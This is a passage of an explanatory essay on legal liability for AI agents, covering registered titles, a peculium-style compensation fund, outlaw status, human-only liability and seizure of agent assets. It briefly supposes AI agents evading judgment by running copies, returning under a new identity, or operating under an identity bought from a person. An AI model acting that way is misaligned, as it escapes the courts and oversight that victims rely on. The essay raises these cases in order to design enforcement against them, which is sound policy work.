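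The ship analogy has a serious limitation, because a court that seizes one copy of an AI may leave another running, whereas a ship in harbour cannot also be at sea. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and starts again under a new name. They conclude that institutions would have to make changing identity difficult for AIs, as it is for humans. The thing a court seizes must therefore be scarce. They propose a registered title that gives an AI the right to do business, and a fund modelled on the Roman *peculium*, money that an owner set aside for an enslaved person to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. An AI's fund, or an insurance policy, would still pay victims even if every copy of the AI disappeared.

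An AI that lost its title would become an outlaw, as people could in medieval Europe. Businesses that served it would risk penalties themselves, and the law might let others take its assets. Many people would then have a reason to enforce a judgment, but also to get a wealthy AI outlawed on false evidence. To prevent an outlaw from returning as a copy, Leibo and colleagues suggest placing new agents from the same source on probation. This works only if the registry knows where the new agents came from. The researchers also warn that poor people might sell their identities to AIs, which could let an outlaw operate under a person's name.

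### Keeping responsibility with people

Many people want the law to hold only humans and their companies responsible. California attorney general Rob Bonta said "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" when he announced the suit against OpenAI, as quoted by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill confirming that an AI is not a person and that nobody can use one as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

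Europe had a similar argument in 2017, after the European Parliament proposed considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, under which the robots would have to compensate for any damage they caused. Hundreds of experts signed an open letter opposing the idea on technical, ethical and legal grounds, and later EU proposals dropped it. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that recounts the episode, argues that people mistake unpredictable output for a will. It contrasts claims that AIs deserve recognition as independent actors with an older proposal to give trees legal standing, which was openly a way for humans to protect things they value.

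This objection has less force against the A-corp or the ship analogy, because both are also openly human inventions and neither requires an AI to have a will. A better reason to be wary of them is that they could become liability shields. A company could assign risky work to an AI entity with $1,000 in the bank, keep the profits and leave victims with the losses. Letting victims recover first from the entity and then from any human or company that had profited or been careless would remove much of that advantage.

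Holding only humans responsible works well in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where there is a company to sue. It is harder when an agent's creator has died and its money goes to nobody. Even then, a court might not have to treat the agent as a person. American authorities already bring cases against property itself, such as cash they suspect came from crime, without giving the property any rights. A court could use a similar procedure to seize a harmful agent's money, if the court could reach it, and order hosting companies to turn the agent off.

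That could stop an agent after it had done harm but might not deter it beforehand. Arbel and colleagues, like Ball, want agents to have a lawful livelihood that they could lose by committing a crime, which means letting them use property and make contracts. Those who would keep responsibility with people must either accept weaker deterrence of ownerless agents or prevent such agents from becoming common.
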